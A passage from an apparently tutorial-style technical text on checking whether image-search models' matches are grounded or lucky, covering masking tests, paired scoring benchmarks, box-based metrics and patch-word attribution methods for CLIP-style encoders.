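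Longer descriptions can raise the score much further. Stone and colleagues tested their model on DOCCI, a collection whose descriptions average 136 words and whose pictures include deliberate small variations in pose, background or action. Their model's Recall@1 was 94.5 percent, against 58.4 percent for CLIP. On COCO, the two models were closer, at 56.3 and 37.8 percent.

A more detailed caption doesn't ensure a better-grounded match, though. If our query became "a boy in a red cap swinging a bat in a park" and only one picture in the gallery showed a red cap, a model could find that picture without recognising the bat. Each added detail rules out some wrong pictures, but it also gives the model another way to find the right one.

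Hendriksen and colleagues also altered the captions in 13 ways, including shuffled words, synonyms and typing errors. Shuffling all the words usually lowered scores the most. For the model ALIGN on COCO, it reduced the sum of Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 from 116.1 to 85.8, while typing errors reduced it only to 103.1. The models evidently respond to word order, or at least to how natural the text is. But ALIGN kept about three quarters of its score with captions that no longer made clear who was doing what to whom. Like the object-only baseline, this result shows that much of the benchmark did not require that information.

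A few alterations improved the result. For example, misspelling "couple" as "coupel" in "a red rose is sitting next to a couple of mugs" raised Recall@1. The misspelling adds no information about the rose or the mugs, so a better description cannot explain the new hit, but Recall@1 counts it the same as any other.

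## Changing the picture or the query to see whether the score follows

An evaluator can test whether a match is grounded or lucky by removing the content that makes the picture relevant and seeing how far the score falls.

The test starts with a query *q* and a relevant picture *x* that ranks high. The evaluator decides which content makes the picture relevant, such as the bat, and makes a copy without it, $x^-$. A second copy, $x^0$, has an edit of the same kind and size in a place that doesn't matter to the query. The system embeds both copies as it embedded the original. The effect of the content is the loss from removing it minus the loss from the control edit:

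$$E = [\,s(x,q)-s(x^-,q)\,]-[\,s(x,q)-s(x^0,q)\,] = s(x^0,q)-s(x^-,q)$$

If the original scores 0.30, the copy without the bat 0.26 and the control copy 0.29, removing the bat lowers the score by 0.04. The control edit, which is the same size, lowers it by 0.01, so the bat itself accounts for the other 0.03.

The evaluator then replaces the original in the gallery with each copy in turn and repeats the search. The same drop in score can move a picture down hundreds of places among similar photographs, or leave its rank unchanged.

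### Covering the bat in picture B

In the toy ranking where the model mistakes skis for a bat, picture B's value for the bat comes from its best-matching region. The skis score 0.7 and the real bat 0.2. If a picture with neither gets 0.1, as D did, greying out parts of B has these effects:

| Greyed out in B | Value for the bat | Mean | B's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.750 | 1 |
| A patch of grass | 0.7 | 0.750 | 1 |
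| The real bat | 0.7 | 0.750 | 1 |
| The skis | 0.2 | 0.583 | 4 |
| The bat and the skis | 0.1 | 0.550 | 4 |

Covering the real bat does not change the score, so B is a lucky match. Covering the skis shows where the score came from, but that result alone would not be enough to call the match lucky, because the real bat might also have contributed.

Covering the skis drops B to fourth place. When a developer repaired the model, B fell only to third, because the repair also lowered C. Here the unrepaired model still misidentifies C's ski as a bat, so C stays above B.

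The skis are an obvious region to cover in this example. In a real photograph, the evaluator may need help choosing a region from an attribution map, which estimates how much each region contributed to the score.

### Masked regions and replaced phrases

In *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions*, Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited pictures and captions to test CAFT, their model for long captions. CAFT matches parts of a caption with regions of the picture at an intermediate stage, then matches the whole caption with the whole picture. They compared it with LongCLIP and DeBias-CLIP, two versions of CLIP trained further on long captions.

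The test used 2,455 pictures with long captions and an outline of the region that each annotated phrase describes. For a picture *x* and its caption *t*, with *x′* and *t′* for the pair after the edit, the normalized similarity drop is

$$\Delta = \frac{s(x,t)-s(x',t')}{m}$$

Here *m* is the model's average score for all the unedited pairs. If that average is 0.30 and an edit lowers one pair from 0.32 to 0.30, the drop is 6.7 percent.

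For the first intervention, the researchers picked one phrase at random for each picture, greyed out the region it described and left the caption unchanged. The score fell by an average of 1.41 percent for LongCLIP, 3.02 percent for DeBias-CLIP and 6.54 percent for CAFT.

For the second, they kept the picture and replaced a phrase in the caption with one from another caption or from elsewhere in the same caption. The same-caption version is harder because every phrase still describes something in the picture. If B's caption were "a boy swings a bat while skis lean on a bench", it might become "a boy swings a bench while skis lean on a bench". The score of a model that only checks which things are present would hardly change. CAFT's score dropped by 5.76 percent on average in this version, and it dropped more than the other two models' scores in both versions.

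These results suggest that CAFT's scores depend more on local content, but the size of the difference is uncertain. Woo and colleagues do not report a test with masks of equal size elsewhere in the picture, so CAFT may react more strongly to any grey patch, because it divides pictures into pieces that follow visible edges and a grey shape creates new edges.

The normalization is also imperfect, because CLIP gives even unrelated pairs a positive score. If matching pairs average 0.30 and mismatched pairs 0.20, a drop of 0.01 is 3.3 percent of the matching average but 10 percent of the gap between the two averages. This gap varies between models, so dividing by it would be better.

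Changing the query can't expose a lucky match like B's. If we remove "bat" from our query, B's toy score becomes 0.775, the mean of its scores for the boy and the park, and D overtakes it with 0.9. This shows that B's first place depended on the word "bat", but only an edit to the picture can reveal that the word was matching the skis.

### Edited copies that compete with the original

*RoCOCO* (Park, Um and colleagues, 2023) added edited captions and pictures to the COCO test set to see whether they would rank above the originals. The models it tested are now old, but its design measures how an edit changes the ranking as well as the score.

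In the caption test, the task was to retrieve each picture's own captions from 25,000 originals and 25,000 copies with one word changed. For one picture, the model BLIP ranked a caption about a woman holding a red gun above the correct one, in which she holds a red umbrella. When the new words were random, Recall@1 fell from 81.9 to 48.4 percent for BLIP and from 56.0 to 41.4 percent for CLIP's ViT-L/14. BLIP's score fell less, to 59.3 percent, when the new word came from the same category as the original, such as one colour for another.

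These figures are close to a worst case, because Park and colleagues chose the noun that mattered least to the text embedding. They measured a word's influence by deleting it from the caption *t*:

$$\mathrm{EI}(w) = 1-\cos(\mathbf{z}_t,\ \mathbf{z}_{t\setminus w})$$

Which noun is deleted from a caption makes a large difference. In a separate test that added copies of the captions with one noun missing, CLIP's Recall@1 fell to 39.2 percent when the missing noun was the least influential one, but only to 48.6 percent when it was the most influential.

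The same measure gives a quick check on a query. For embeddings of length 1, deleting a word can't change any picture's score by more than √(2·EI). If deleting "bat" gives an EI of 0.0002, no score changes by more than 0.02, so the word can affect the order only of pictures whose scores are close.

Changing the picture gives a test closer to image search. Park and colleagues copied 5,000 pictures and pasted a piece of an unrelated photograph into each copy. When the patch covered a tenth of the picture, CLIP's text-to-image Recall@1 fell from 36.1 to 27.6 percent, and an altered picture ranked first for about as many queries as a correct original did.

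Some of these losses are real errors. For a query about two children holding bats, BLIP ranked the original image below a copy in which the patch hid one boy's face. But if the patch covers only sky, the copy still fits the query, and ranking it first does no harm. An evaluator has to record what each patch covered to tell real errors from harmless losses.

### Right both before and after the edit

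A system can rank the right picture higher for an irrelevant reason, such as brighter colours. Paired scoring guards against this by adding a second query that matches the edited picture and giving credit only if the system gets both queries right. Suppose an editor replaces the bat in picture B with an umbrella. A system that always ranks the brighter picture higher will get either the bat query or the umbrella query right, but not both, so it receives no credit.

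With *t* for the caption that fits picture *x*, and *t′* for the one that fits its edited copy *x′*, a case passes the text-to-image test if

$$s(x,t)>s(x',t)\quad\text{and}\quad s(x',t')>s(x,t')$$

The image-to-text test compares the two captions for each picture in the same way. A case passes the group test if it passes both tests, which means the two correct pairings have the two highest of the four scores. Random scores would do this one time in six, because four of the 24 possible orders put the correct pairings on top.

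*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) applied this scoring to 22 dual encoders in October 2026. An image generator made 80 realistic scenes and 1,776 edited copies, each with one change, such as to an object's colour, the number of objects or their positions. On average, 8 percent of the pixels differ within a pair, compared with about 97 percent in several older benchmarks that pair two separate scenes. The table gives group scores in percent for four of the encoders. BiVLC and Winoground are older benchmarks that pair separate scenes.

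| Model | CompoSET | BiVLC | Winoground |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 4.4 | 47.2 | 7.5 |
| NegCLIP | 7.0 | 55.3 | 8.0 |
| DreamLIP | 13.7 | 53.9 | 11.5 |
| SigLIP 2 SO400M | 13.9 | 49.5 | 15.2 |

SigLIP 2 scored 13.9 percent on CompoSET, the best result of all 22 models but below the 16.7 percent expected from random scores. Delisle and Perona conclude that the high scores on older tests probably come from differences between the scenes. These differences may explain much of the gap between CompoSET and BiVLC scores, although CompoSET's scenes are also more crowded, with about 21 objects each compared with 6. They can't be the whole explanation, because Winoground also pairs separate scenes and models score just as low on it. Winoground's two captions contain the same words in different arrangements, which is hard for these models in any setting.

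A group score below chance doesn't mean that a search would usually pick the wrong picture, as these invented scores show:

| Query | Picture B | B with an umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| "a boy swinging a bat" | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| "a boy swinging an umbrella" | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Both searches rank the right picture first. The case fails the group test only because the second picture scores higher with the bat text than with its own. A model with a fixed preference for one wording will fail many such cases. Delisle and Perona report such a preference on another benchmark, where a CLIP model was right for 92.2 percent of the pictures where "on" was the correct word but only 22.3 percent of those where "under" was. The text-to-image score is the relevant one for image search, and it is never lower than the group score.

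The encoders scored between 17.2 and 52.4 percent when an edit gave one object a new colour, but 21 of the 22 scored 5.8 percent or less when two objects exchanged colours. This fits Koishigarina and colleagues' finding that CLIP's similarity score hardly uses the information about which colour belongs to which object.

On a subset of 200 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.5 percent by comparing two options at a time. This method is too slow for searching a large gallery, but it could check a short list of results.

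### Grounded accuracy in question answering

*The Illusion of Grounding* (Basavaraj and Chandel, November 2026) uses a paired measure for models that answer questions from a picture and a retrieved text. These models do not rank pictures, so the results can't be used to estimate lucky matches in image search.

Each model answered 2,000 questions about COCO pictures, such as "What color is the bus?", once with a correct document and once with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. Grounded accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both times. The illusion gap is the model's accuracy with the correct document minus its grounded accuracy.

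| Model | Accuracy with correct document | Grounded accuracy | Illusion gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 92.7 | 53.5 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94.2 | 43.5 | 50.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 93.9 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| LLaVA-0.5B | 92.5 | 23.4 | 69.1 |

On 500 of the questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash was 96.8 percent accurate with the correct document and had an illusion gap of 36.8 points. The four open models have nearly the same ordinary accuracy, but their grounded accuracy differs by 30 points.

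Basavaraj and Chandel interpret the gap as accuracy that came from the document. Some of it probably is, but a model may also get the right answer from the picture alone and then change it when a document contradicts it. When they replaced LLaVA-0.5B's answer with the one it gave from the picture alone, accuracy with false documents rose from 24 to about 68 percent. So the model could answer many of these questions from the picture, but the false document led it to a wrong answer.

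They also paired questions so that in one the picture shows A and the document claims B, and in the other the reverse. LLaVA-1.6 followed the document both times in 40.9 percent of pairs, but in another 40.6 percent it gave the same answer both times, whichever source supported it. A test in only one direction would have counted some of those repeated answers as following the text, even though the model was just favouring one of the two words.

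An evaluator of image search could adapt the idea by requiring a picture to rank high before the edit and below every picture that still satisfies the query afterwards. B fails this test because it still outscores A, 0.750 to 0.600, when B's bat is greyed out and only A still fits the query.

### When the edit itself changes the score

Masks produce pictures unlike any in the training data. When Meivar and Avidan replaced the surroundings with grey, for instance, the search results shifted towards kites and other objects on plain backgrounds. A mask can also reveal the object it is supposed to hide. A grey patch with the exact outline of a bat, in the hands of a boy in mid-swing, still looks like a bat. The control mask elsewhere in the picture deals with the first problem. A larger rectangular mask deals with the second, as long as the control mask is enlarged to match.

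The choice of filling also matters, but there is little evidence on which is best. *CFPO* (2026), a training method for models that reason about pictures, replaces parts of a picture's internal representation rather than its pixels. Filling the gaps with the average representation gave a final accuracy of 55.30 percent, and adding noise gave 55.01, a difference too small to show which is better. It is safer to repeat the test with several fillings, such as grey, blur and a plausible background, and to rely on the result only if it holds for all of them.

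An image editor can replace the bat with realistic background, but it may also change other things. In *TECCI*, Agrawal, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had people rate five leading editors on deliberately difficult requests. The best one, Nano Banana Pro, left the rest of the picture intact in 42.1 percent of cases. Most editors could change a colour fairly easily, but adding or removing an object was among the hardest requests. *CLIPAway* (2024) describes a related fault in older generators, which often put something new where the removed object had been.

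Generated content may even raise the score. *Invisible Relevance Bias* (2023) found that retrieval models tended to rank AI-generated pictures above real ones that fitted the query equally well. A copy without the bat could therefore keep its rank because the editor had redrawn part of it. The control copy should be made with the same editor by removing an irrelevant object, so that both pictures contain generated content.

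People should also check the edits without knowing which pictures are edited. For *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), a test of whether models notice that an essential part of an object is gone, three annotators looked at 452 edited pictures and their originals in shuffled order. An edit went back for more work if at least two annotators did not report the part as missing, or if at least two rated the traces of editing at 4 or more out of 5. The final edits still averaged 2.8 on that scale, compared with 1.4 for the originals, so this kind of check reduces the traces but does not remove them. Every picture also went through the same resizing and JPEG compression, which is sensible because embeddings contain information about compression.

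Redundant cues can completely hide a score's dependence on them. If B's real bat were clear enough to score 0.7, as the skis do, covering either one would leave the mean at 0.750, and the evaluator might conclude that neither mattered. Covering both would lower it to 0.550, so an evaluator should cover suspected cues both separately and together. By the strict definition, this version of B is still a lucky match, because it keeps its score without the bat. But the bat alone would also produce that score, so B would keep its rank in a gallery without skis. An evaluator should report both facts.

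An edited caption may be easy to spot as false because it reads badly, which is how a language model could do so well on the word-order part of ARO without any pictures. According to Delisle and Perona, a later benchmark, SugarCrepe, reduced this problem by using more fluent false captions and human filtering. Evaluators can check for it by running a text-only model on the same captions. Paired scoring also helps, because each caption is right for one of the two pictures, so a model that always prefers the better-written caption gets half the comparisons wrong.

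Queries need a control edit as well. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (Tran and Rossetto, 2025), a study of video search, found that CLIP's rankings were sensitive even to changes in punctuation and capital letters. So if deleting "bat" reorders the results, the loss of meaning may not be the only cause. *What Does the Caption Really Say?* (2026) replaces the word with a meaningless one that keeps its capitalization and any plural ending, and that the text encoder splits into the same number of pieces. The rest of the query is unchanged, so a change in score is more likely to come from the missing meaning.

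## Finding which part of the picture earned the match

Some search systems return each picture with a box around the region that matched the query, which suggests which part an evaluator should cover in a masking test. Most return only a score, so the evaluator needs an attribution map.

### Searches that return a box

*Referring Expression Instance Retrieval and A Strong End-to-End Baseline* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sets a task in which each query describes one object, such as a brown dog on a cushion near a fireplace. The system must find the right picture in the gallery and draw a box around the object.

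The usual measure of a box's accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Two boxes of the same size that share half their area have an IoU of 1/3, so a threshold of 0.5 is stricter than it may sound.

BoxRecall@K is the share of queries for which the right object is among the first *K* results and its box is accurate enough:

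$$\mathrm{BoxRecall@}K(\theta) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \mathbf{1}[\,r_q \le K \ \text{and}\ \mathrm{IoU}(B_q, B_q^{*}) > \theta\,]$$

Here $r_q$ is the described object's rank among all candidate objects in the gallery, $B_q$ is the system's box, $B_q^{*}$ is the annotated box and θ is the threshold. Suppose the query is for a bat, and a system ranks picture B first but draws its box around the skis. This result is a hit under Recall@1 but a miss under BoxRecall@1.

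The dataset, REIRCOCO, has 30,106 pictures, 215,835 objects and 613,548 descriptions. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions from each object's box and category, the picture's caption and information about the surroundings. DeepSeek R1 then removed descriptions that were vague or didn't fit the picture. Each description is supposed to fit only one object in the gallery, but it was checked against its own picture, so some descriptions may also fit objects in other pictures.

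Since no existing system did both jobs, Hao and colleagues built each baseline from two models, one to find the picture and one to draw the box. The table compares the best pair with the larger version of CLARE, their own model. The first column gives ordinary Recall@1 on the same data. For the pair, this is the score for SigLIP alone.

| System | Recall@1 | BoxRecall@1, IoU above 0.5 | BoxRecall@1, IoU above 0.9 |
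|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, then DeepSeek-VL2 | 23.25 | 18.52 | 15.04 |
| CLARE | 36.40 | 29.53 | 21.12 |

For about a fifth of the queries where CLARE ranked the right picture first, its box missed the object or overlapped it too little. These are good cases to check for lucky matches, since the picture may have ranked first because of something else in it.

A correct box is stronger evidence of a grounded match in CLARE than in the baseline. In the baseline, SigLIP ranks the pictures and DeepSeek-VL2 then looks for the object. A correct box shows that DeepSeek-VL2 could find the object, but SigLIP may have ranked the picture highly for its background. CLARE embeds each candidate object separately and compares the query with all of them, so the object in the box is the one that produced the score. But part of that score can still come from outside the box, because CLARE's object embeddings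 include information from the rest of the scene to help with phrases such as "near the fireplace".

In *ReSeDis*, Huang, Zhang and Satoh (2025) built a similar benchmark with 7,088 COCO pictures and 9,664 descriptions. They grouped similar pictures and produced descriptions to tell them apart. Each description belongs to one picture but may refer to several objects in it, such as a bride and groom.

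They present their metric as a joint measure of retrieval and localization, but it consists of two separate numbers: the share of searches that find the right picture, and the precision of the boxes at an overlap of at least 50 percent. Their baseline uses the object detector YOLOv8 to propose boxes and CLIP to compare each box's contents with the description. It ranked the right picture first in 21.2 percent of searches, but its box precision was only about 3 percent. If that precision is a share of all searches, about 15 percent of the searches that found the right picture also had a correct box. If it is a share of only those searches, the figure is about 3 percent. BoxRecall@K avoids this ambiguity because a query counts only if it finds the right picture and has a correct box.

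When Huang and colleagues replaced the detector's boxes with the annotated ones, the share of correct pictures rose to 23.3 percent, but box precision fell slightly. They suggest that YOLOv8's boxes may fit the objects' edges better, but an annotated box fits its own object perfectly by definition, so CLIP more likely chose the wrong object.

An older study, *OVIS* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021), offers a way to tell a badly drawn box from a box on the wrong object. *OVIS* searched about 117,000 pictures for regions that matched short queries such as "accordion". The researchers first moved all the correct regions above the wrong ones and counted the improvement as ordering error. They then lowered the required IoU to 0.01 and counted the further improvement as box error. They attributed the remaining error to pictures that didn't contain the object. For "accordion", average precision was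 80 percent, and the three kinds of error accounted for the other 8, 4 and 8 points, in that order.

At a threshold of 0.01, a loose box around the bat in picture B would pass, while a box around the skis would fail unless the skis and the bat overlapped. But this analysis would put the skis in the last group, together with pictures that have no bat, so an evaluator looking for lucky matches should count the two cases separately.

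### One number for the ranking and the box

LocScore, a measure from Choi, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Patch-wise Retrieval*, combines the quality of a ranking with the accuracy of its boxes. The task is image-to-image search, where the query is a picture of a particular object and the system has to find other pictures of the same object. For a query with *I* relevant pictures,

$$\mathrm{LocScore} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \frac{h_i}{r_i}\,\mathrm{IoU}_i$$

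where $r_i$ is the rank of relevant picture *i*, $h_i$ is the number of relevant pictures found up to that rank, and $\mathrm{IoU}_i$ is the overlap between the system's box and the annotated one. Without the last factor, this is average precision. LocScore can therefore never exceed average precision, and it equals it only if every box is perfect.

Suppose a query has two relevant pictures, at ranks 1 and 3, and their boxes have overlaps of 0.6 and 0.1.

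| Rank | $h_i/r_i$ | Overlap | $h_i/r_i$ × overlap | $h_i/r_i$ if overlap is at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.600 | 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0 |
| Mean | 0.833 | | 0.333 | 0.5 |

Average precision is 0.833, and LocScore is 0.333. The last column shows another version of LocScore, which gives full credit to every box that reaches a threshold of 0.5 and none to the others. This score is 0.5.

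Swapping the two overlaps would leave average precision the same but lower LocScore to 0.25. LocScore gives the most weight to boxes on the highest-ranked pictures, which Choi and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

They used LocScore to compare two ways of searching. The usual way, with global features, represents each picture by a single embedding. Their own method, Patchify, divides the picture into grids of 1, 4, 9 and 16 patches and embeds all 30 patches separately. The most similar patch determines the picture's score and serves as its box. With CLIP as the encoder, the results on INSTRE, a benchmark for this task, were:

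| Features | Mean average precision | LocScore |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 73.84 | 18.10 |
| Patches | 87.57 | 30.37 |

A low LocScore on a correct picture can mean the match was lucky, but it can also have two harmless causes, so the gap between the two columns can't be read as the share of lucky matches. Choi and colleagues come close to reading it that way when they say that a low score on a correct picture means the search relied on irrelevant content.

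With global features, the only possible box is the whole picture, so the overlap is the share of the picture that the object fills. If a mug fills a fifth of the picture, the overlap is 0.2, even if the model responded only to the mug.

The patch grid limits the overlap. The smallest patch covers 1/16 of the picture, or 6.25 percent, so a mug that fills 1 percent of the picture can have an overlap of at most 0.16 with any patch. Choi and colleagues mention this limit.

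In another experiment, they used SigLIP as the encoder throughout and replaced the grid of patches with up to 20 boxes from an object detector. On INSTRE, LocScore rose from 24.29 to 71.44, but mean average precision rose only from 87.01 to 92.96. The shape of the patches evidently caused most of the low LocScore.

A fairer measure would divide each overlap by the best overlap any patch in that picture could get. The small mug would then score 1 if the system chose the best patch, and 0 if it chose a patch without the mug.

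Patchify's boxes have one advantage over CLARE's. The encoder processes each patch separately, so nothing outside the winning patch can raise the picture's score. An evaluator who finds no bat in that patch can be sure the score did not come from one.

### Better boxes and better rankings

Localization and retrieval often improve together, but one can improve without the other. Datta, Sikka and colleagues (2019) found this in *Align2Ground*, using models trained on COCO pictures and captions, without boxes for the phrases. They measured how often each model ranked the right picture first for a caption, and how often it found the right region for a phrase in another dataset, Visual Genome.

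| Model | Recall@1 | Phrases located, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the whole picture with the whole caption | 39.3 | 12.2 |
| Averages the matches between regions and phrases | 48.4 | 10.8 |
| Align2Ground, always using the best region | 40.3 | 14.5 |
| Align2Ground, choosing among the best three | 56.6 | 14.7 |

The second model was better at retrieval than the first but located fewer phrases. Datta and colleagues explain that averaging lets a few strong matches, such as "person", make up for phrases the model hasn't learned to locate, such as "sitting". In the same way, the boy and the park made up for the missing bat in picture D.

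Align2Ground first picks a region for each phrase, then builds the picture's embedding from only those regions. A wrong region therefore does more harm, so training more strongly favors the right one. During training, one of its two versions always uses the best-scoring region, while the other picks one of the best three at random. The two versions located phrases almost equally well, but their Recall@1 differed by 16.3 points.

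These models are old, and all of them were poor at locating phrases. When Datta and colleagues trained them on Flickr30k instead, averaging improved retrieval and slightly improved localization. Still, a better retrieval score did not guarantee better localization. The two versions of Align2Ground were similar in localization but very different in retrieval.

### Why one heat map is not enough

For a system that returns no box, the usual attribution map is a heat map, which colours each region by its contribution to the score. A single heat map is seriously limited here because a similarity score depends on combinations of things in the picture and words in the query.

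Suppose we could divide picture B's score among its regions and the query's words. The table shows two invented cases. In the first, the model reads the picture correctly, and the bench the skis lean on helps it recognise a park. In the second, it mistakes the skis for a bat, and the real bat counts only as evidence of a park.

| Region | Read correctly: "bat" | Read correctly: "park" | Skis misread: "bat" | Skis misread: "park" | Total in both cases |
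|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bat | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Skis and bench | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

Only the separate values for each region-word pair show the difference between the two cases. An ordinary heat map shows just the totals in the last column, which are the same in both. Highlighting the words doesn't help either, because "bat" and "park" each contribute 0.04 in both cases.

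### Dividing the score among patches and words

Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derived a way to calculate these values for a dual encoder. It starts with two neutral inputs, a black picture $x_0$ and a text $t_0$ made only of filler. For a picture *x* and a query *t*, it looks at

$$D = s(x,t) - s(x_0,t) - s(x,t_0) + s(x_0,t_0)$$

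This removes whatever the picture would score without a real query and the query would score without a real picture. If the embeddings have length 1, the score is a dot product, and the expression simplifies to

$$D = (\mathbf{z}_x - \mathbf{z}_{x_0}) \cdot (\mathbf{z}_t - \mathbf{z}_{t_0})$$

The next step divides the first bracket among the features of the picture. The program fades the picture in from black in 50 small steps. At each step, it calculates how the embedding would respond to a small change in each feature, and it averages these responses. For feature *i*, this gives a vector

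$$\mathbf{p}_i = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \mathbf{z}}{\partial x_i}\big(x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the exact version of the average over steps, and α runs from 0 for the black picture to 1 for the real one. Together, the vectors $\mathbf{p}_i$ add up to the first bracket. The same procedure for the text gives vectors $\mathbf{w}_j$ that add up to the second bracket. The contribution of each pair is then

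$$A_{ij} = \mathbf{p}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j$$

The contributions add up to *D*, apart from a small error from using a limited number of steps. The program sums the values for each patch-word pair, so an evaluator can view a heat map for "bat" alone.

Suppose the vector for the real bat is (0.2, 0), the vector for the skis is (0.1, 0.3), and the vector for the word "bat" is (0.1, 0.4). The real bat contributes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to the match, and the skis contribute 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.13. Most of the match therefore comes from the skis.

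The method treats *D* as approximately equal to the score, which is true only if the neutral inputs score close to zero. CLIP gives even unrelated pairs a positive score, so the approximation may be poor. If the four scores in *D* were 0.30, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16, the contributions would add up to 0.11 instead of 0.30. The missing part includes $s(x,t_0)$, the picture's score with an empty query, which can differ from picture to picture and so affect the ranking. This could matter for hubs, the pictures that come up for many unrelated queries.

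The location of a contribution is also uncertain, because Moeller and colleagues applied the method to a late layer of the encoder rather than to the pixels, to save computation. By that layer the patches have already exchanged information, so a patch over the grass may carry information about the bat.

For each object mentioned in a caption, they measured how much of the object's positive contribution came from inside its annotated box. In one CLIP model trained on LAION, a large set of web pictures, the average share ranged from 92 percent for sheep to 7 percent for snowboards, with baseball bats also among the lowest. Thin objects may score low partly because they have less area for the contributions to fall on, but size can't explain everything, because further training on COCO raised the share for most kinds of object.

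For each of three models, they then looked at about 200 cases in which less than 20 percent fell inside the box. About half were scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as baseball fields, bathrooms and offices. In these cases, at least, context was a more common problem than mistaking one object for another, which accounted for only a small share.

When a picture contained two different objects that the caption mentioned, the pairing of one object with the other's name contributed negatively to the score in 65.6 percent of cases. CLIP can therefore lower a score for a mismatch between a region and a word, but it doesn't do so reliably.

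### Hiding patches and words together

A second approach needs no access to the inside of the model. MultiSHAP, by Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, hides different combinations of patches and words and observes how the score changes. For a patch *i*, a word *j* and a set *S* of other visible patches and words, it calculates

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)$$

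where *v* is the score with only the listed parts visible. Suppose the score is 0.26 with both the skis and the word "bat" visible, 0.21 with only the skis, 0.20 with only the word, and 0.19 with neither. Showing the skis raises the score by 0.06 when "bat" is in the query and by 0.02 when it isn't. The difference, 0.04, is the interaction between the two.

The result depends on what else is visible, so MultiSHAP averages it over many random sets of visible parts. This average estimates the Shapley interaction index, a game theory measure of the joint effect of two players in a team. In Wang and Wang's tests, a laptop took 70 seconds to process 128 random sets for one picture and question. At that speed, an evaluator could explain a few search results, but not a large gallery.

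Wang and Wang applied the method to CLIP with pictures from COCO and Flickr30k. For the correct caption "A baby holding a banana in his right hand", the positive interactions were mostly with the banana. When the caption mentioned a watermelon in the left hand instead, the word "watermelon" had strong negative interactions with the banana. A picture of large onions gave a similar result when the caption called them watermelons.

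They also calculated a synergy ratio, the sum of the positive interactions divided by the sum of the absolute values of all interactions. The ratio fell from 0.571 to 0.474 when the banana became a watermelon, and from 0.597 to 0.498 for the onions. Across 500 examples from each dataset, it averaged 0.558 on COCO and 0.537 on Flickr30k.

The ratio is a poor guide to individual matches. It was above one half for only 50.8 percent of the COCO examples, so if most of these were pictures with their own captions, a ratio below one half doesn't indicate a mismatch. It also doesn't depend on where the interactions occur, so a positive interaction between the skis and "bat" raises it as much as one between the real bat and "bat". To find a lucky match, an evaluator has to look at the map for the word.

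### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map is plausible if it highlights what a person would point to, and faithful if it highlights what the score depended on. For a grounded match, a faithful map should also be plausible. But if picture B ranked first because of the skis, a faithful map for "bat" would highlight the skis. A map that highlighted the real bat would be more plausible but would hide the mistake.

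A common test, the pointing game, measures only plausibility, by counting how often the patch with the highest value lies inside the annotated box. For OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model on COCO, Moeller and colleagues' method succeeded in 79.0 percent of cases, and an older method, Interaction-CAM, in 54.6 percent. A failure can mean that the map is wrong or that the model relied on something outside the box. A success can also mislead, because the patch may show background inside the box. The box around a diagonal bat, for example, contains mostly background.

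Deletion is a more direct test of faithfulness. The evaluator removes patches in order of importance on the map and recalculates the score each time. The score should fall faster when the map is more faithful. Moeller and colleagues summarised each test by the area under the score curve, where lower is better. With the same OpenAI model, the area was 16.33 for their own method, 20.47 for a random order and 21.04 for Interaction-CAM. Interaction-CAM, the older method, pointed to the right object more than half the time, but the patches it ranked highest mattered no more to the score than random ones.

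They also ran the test in reverse, adding the most important patches first, and their method again did better than a random order. They still warn that the maps are not guaranteed to be faithful.

As with other masks, part of the fall in the score may come from the unnatural picture. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, take account of this in their method, FIxLIP. It fits a simple formula to the scores of many partly hidden inputs. For a set *M* of visible patches and words, the formula predicts

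$$\hat{v}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i \in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq M} e_{ij}$$

with one number for each patch or word and one for each pair. They define faithfulness by the average squared difference between these predictions and the model's actual scores, so a smaller difference means a more faithful explanation. Each patch or word stays visible with a probability that the evaluator chooses, and a high probability keeps the inputs closer to normal pictures and sentences.

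Because the dual encoder embeds pictures and texts separately, the method needs only 200 embeddings to get 10,000 scores from 100 partly hidden pictures and 100 partly hidden texts. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) follows the same approach for a medical version of CLIP, fitting the formula to scores from randomly hidden inputs.

Ideally, the evaluator should measure prediction error on combinations not used to fit the formula. Even then, a small error is good evidence only for inputs like those in the test. A formula that works well when a few random patches are missing may fail when someone covers the whole bat. It is therefore safest to use a map to choose which regions to cover, then confirm the result with a masking test.

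### The right place, read wrongly

A model can produce a correct box and a faithful map without recognising the object. Suppose a model treats every long, thin piece of sports equipment as a bat. In picture A, its box is on the bat, the map for "bat" highlights the same place, and covering the bat lowers the score. The match is grounded because the score depends on the bat, but the same model would also give picture C a high score for "bat" because of the ski in it.

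The evaluator can expose this fault only by replacing the bat in picture A with a ski, or finding a similar picture with a ski, and checking whether the score falls. Boxes also help little with the word "swinging". They can show that the model found the boy and the bat, but they would be just as accurate if the bat were lying at the boy's feet.

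## Checking results part by part and estimating the share of lucky matches

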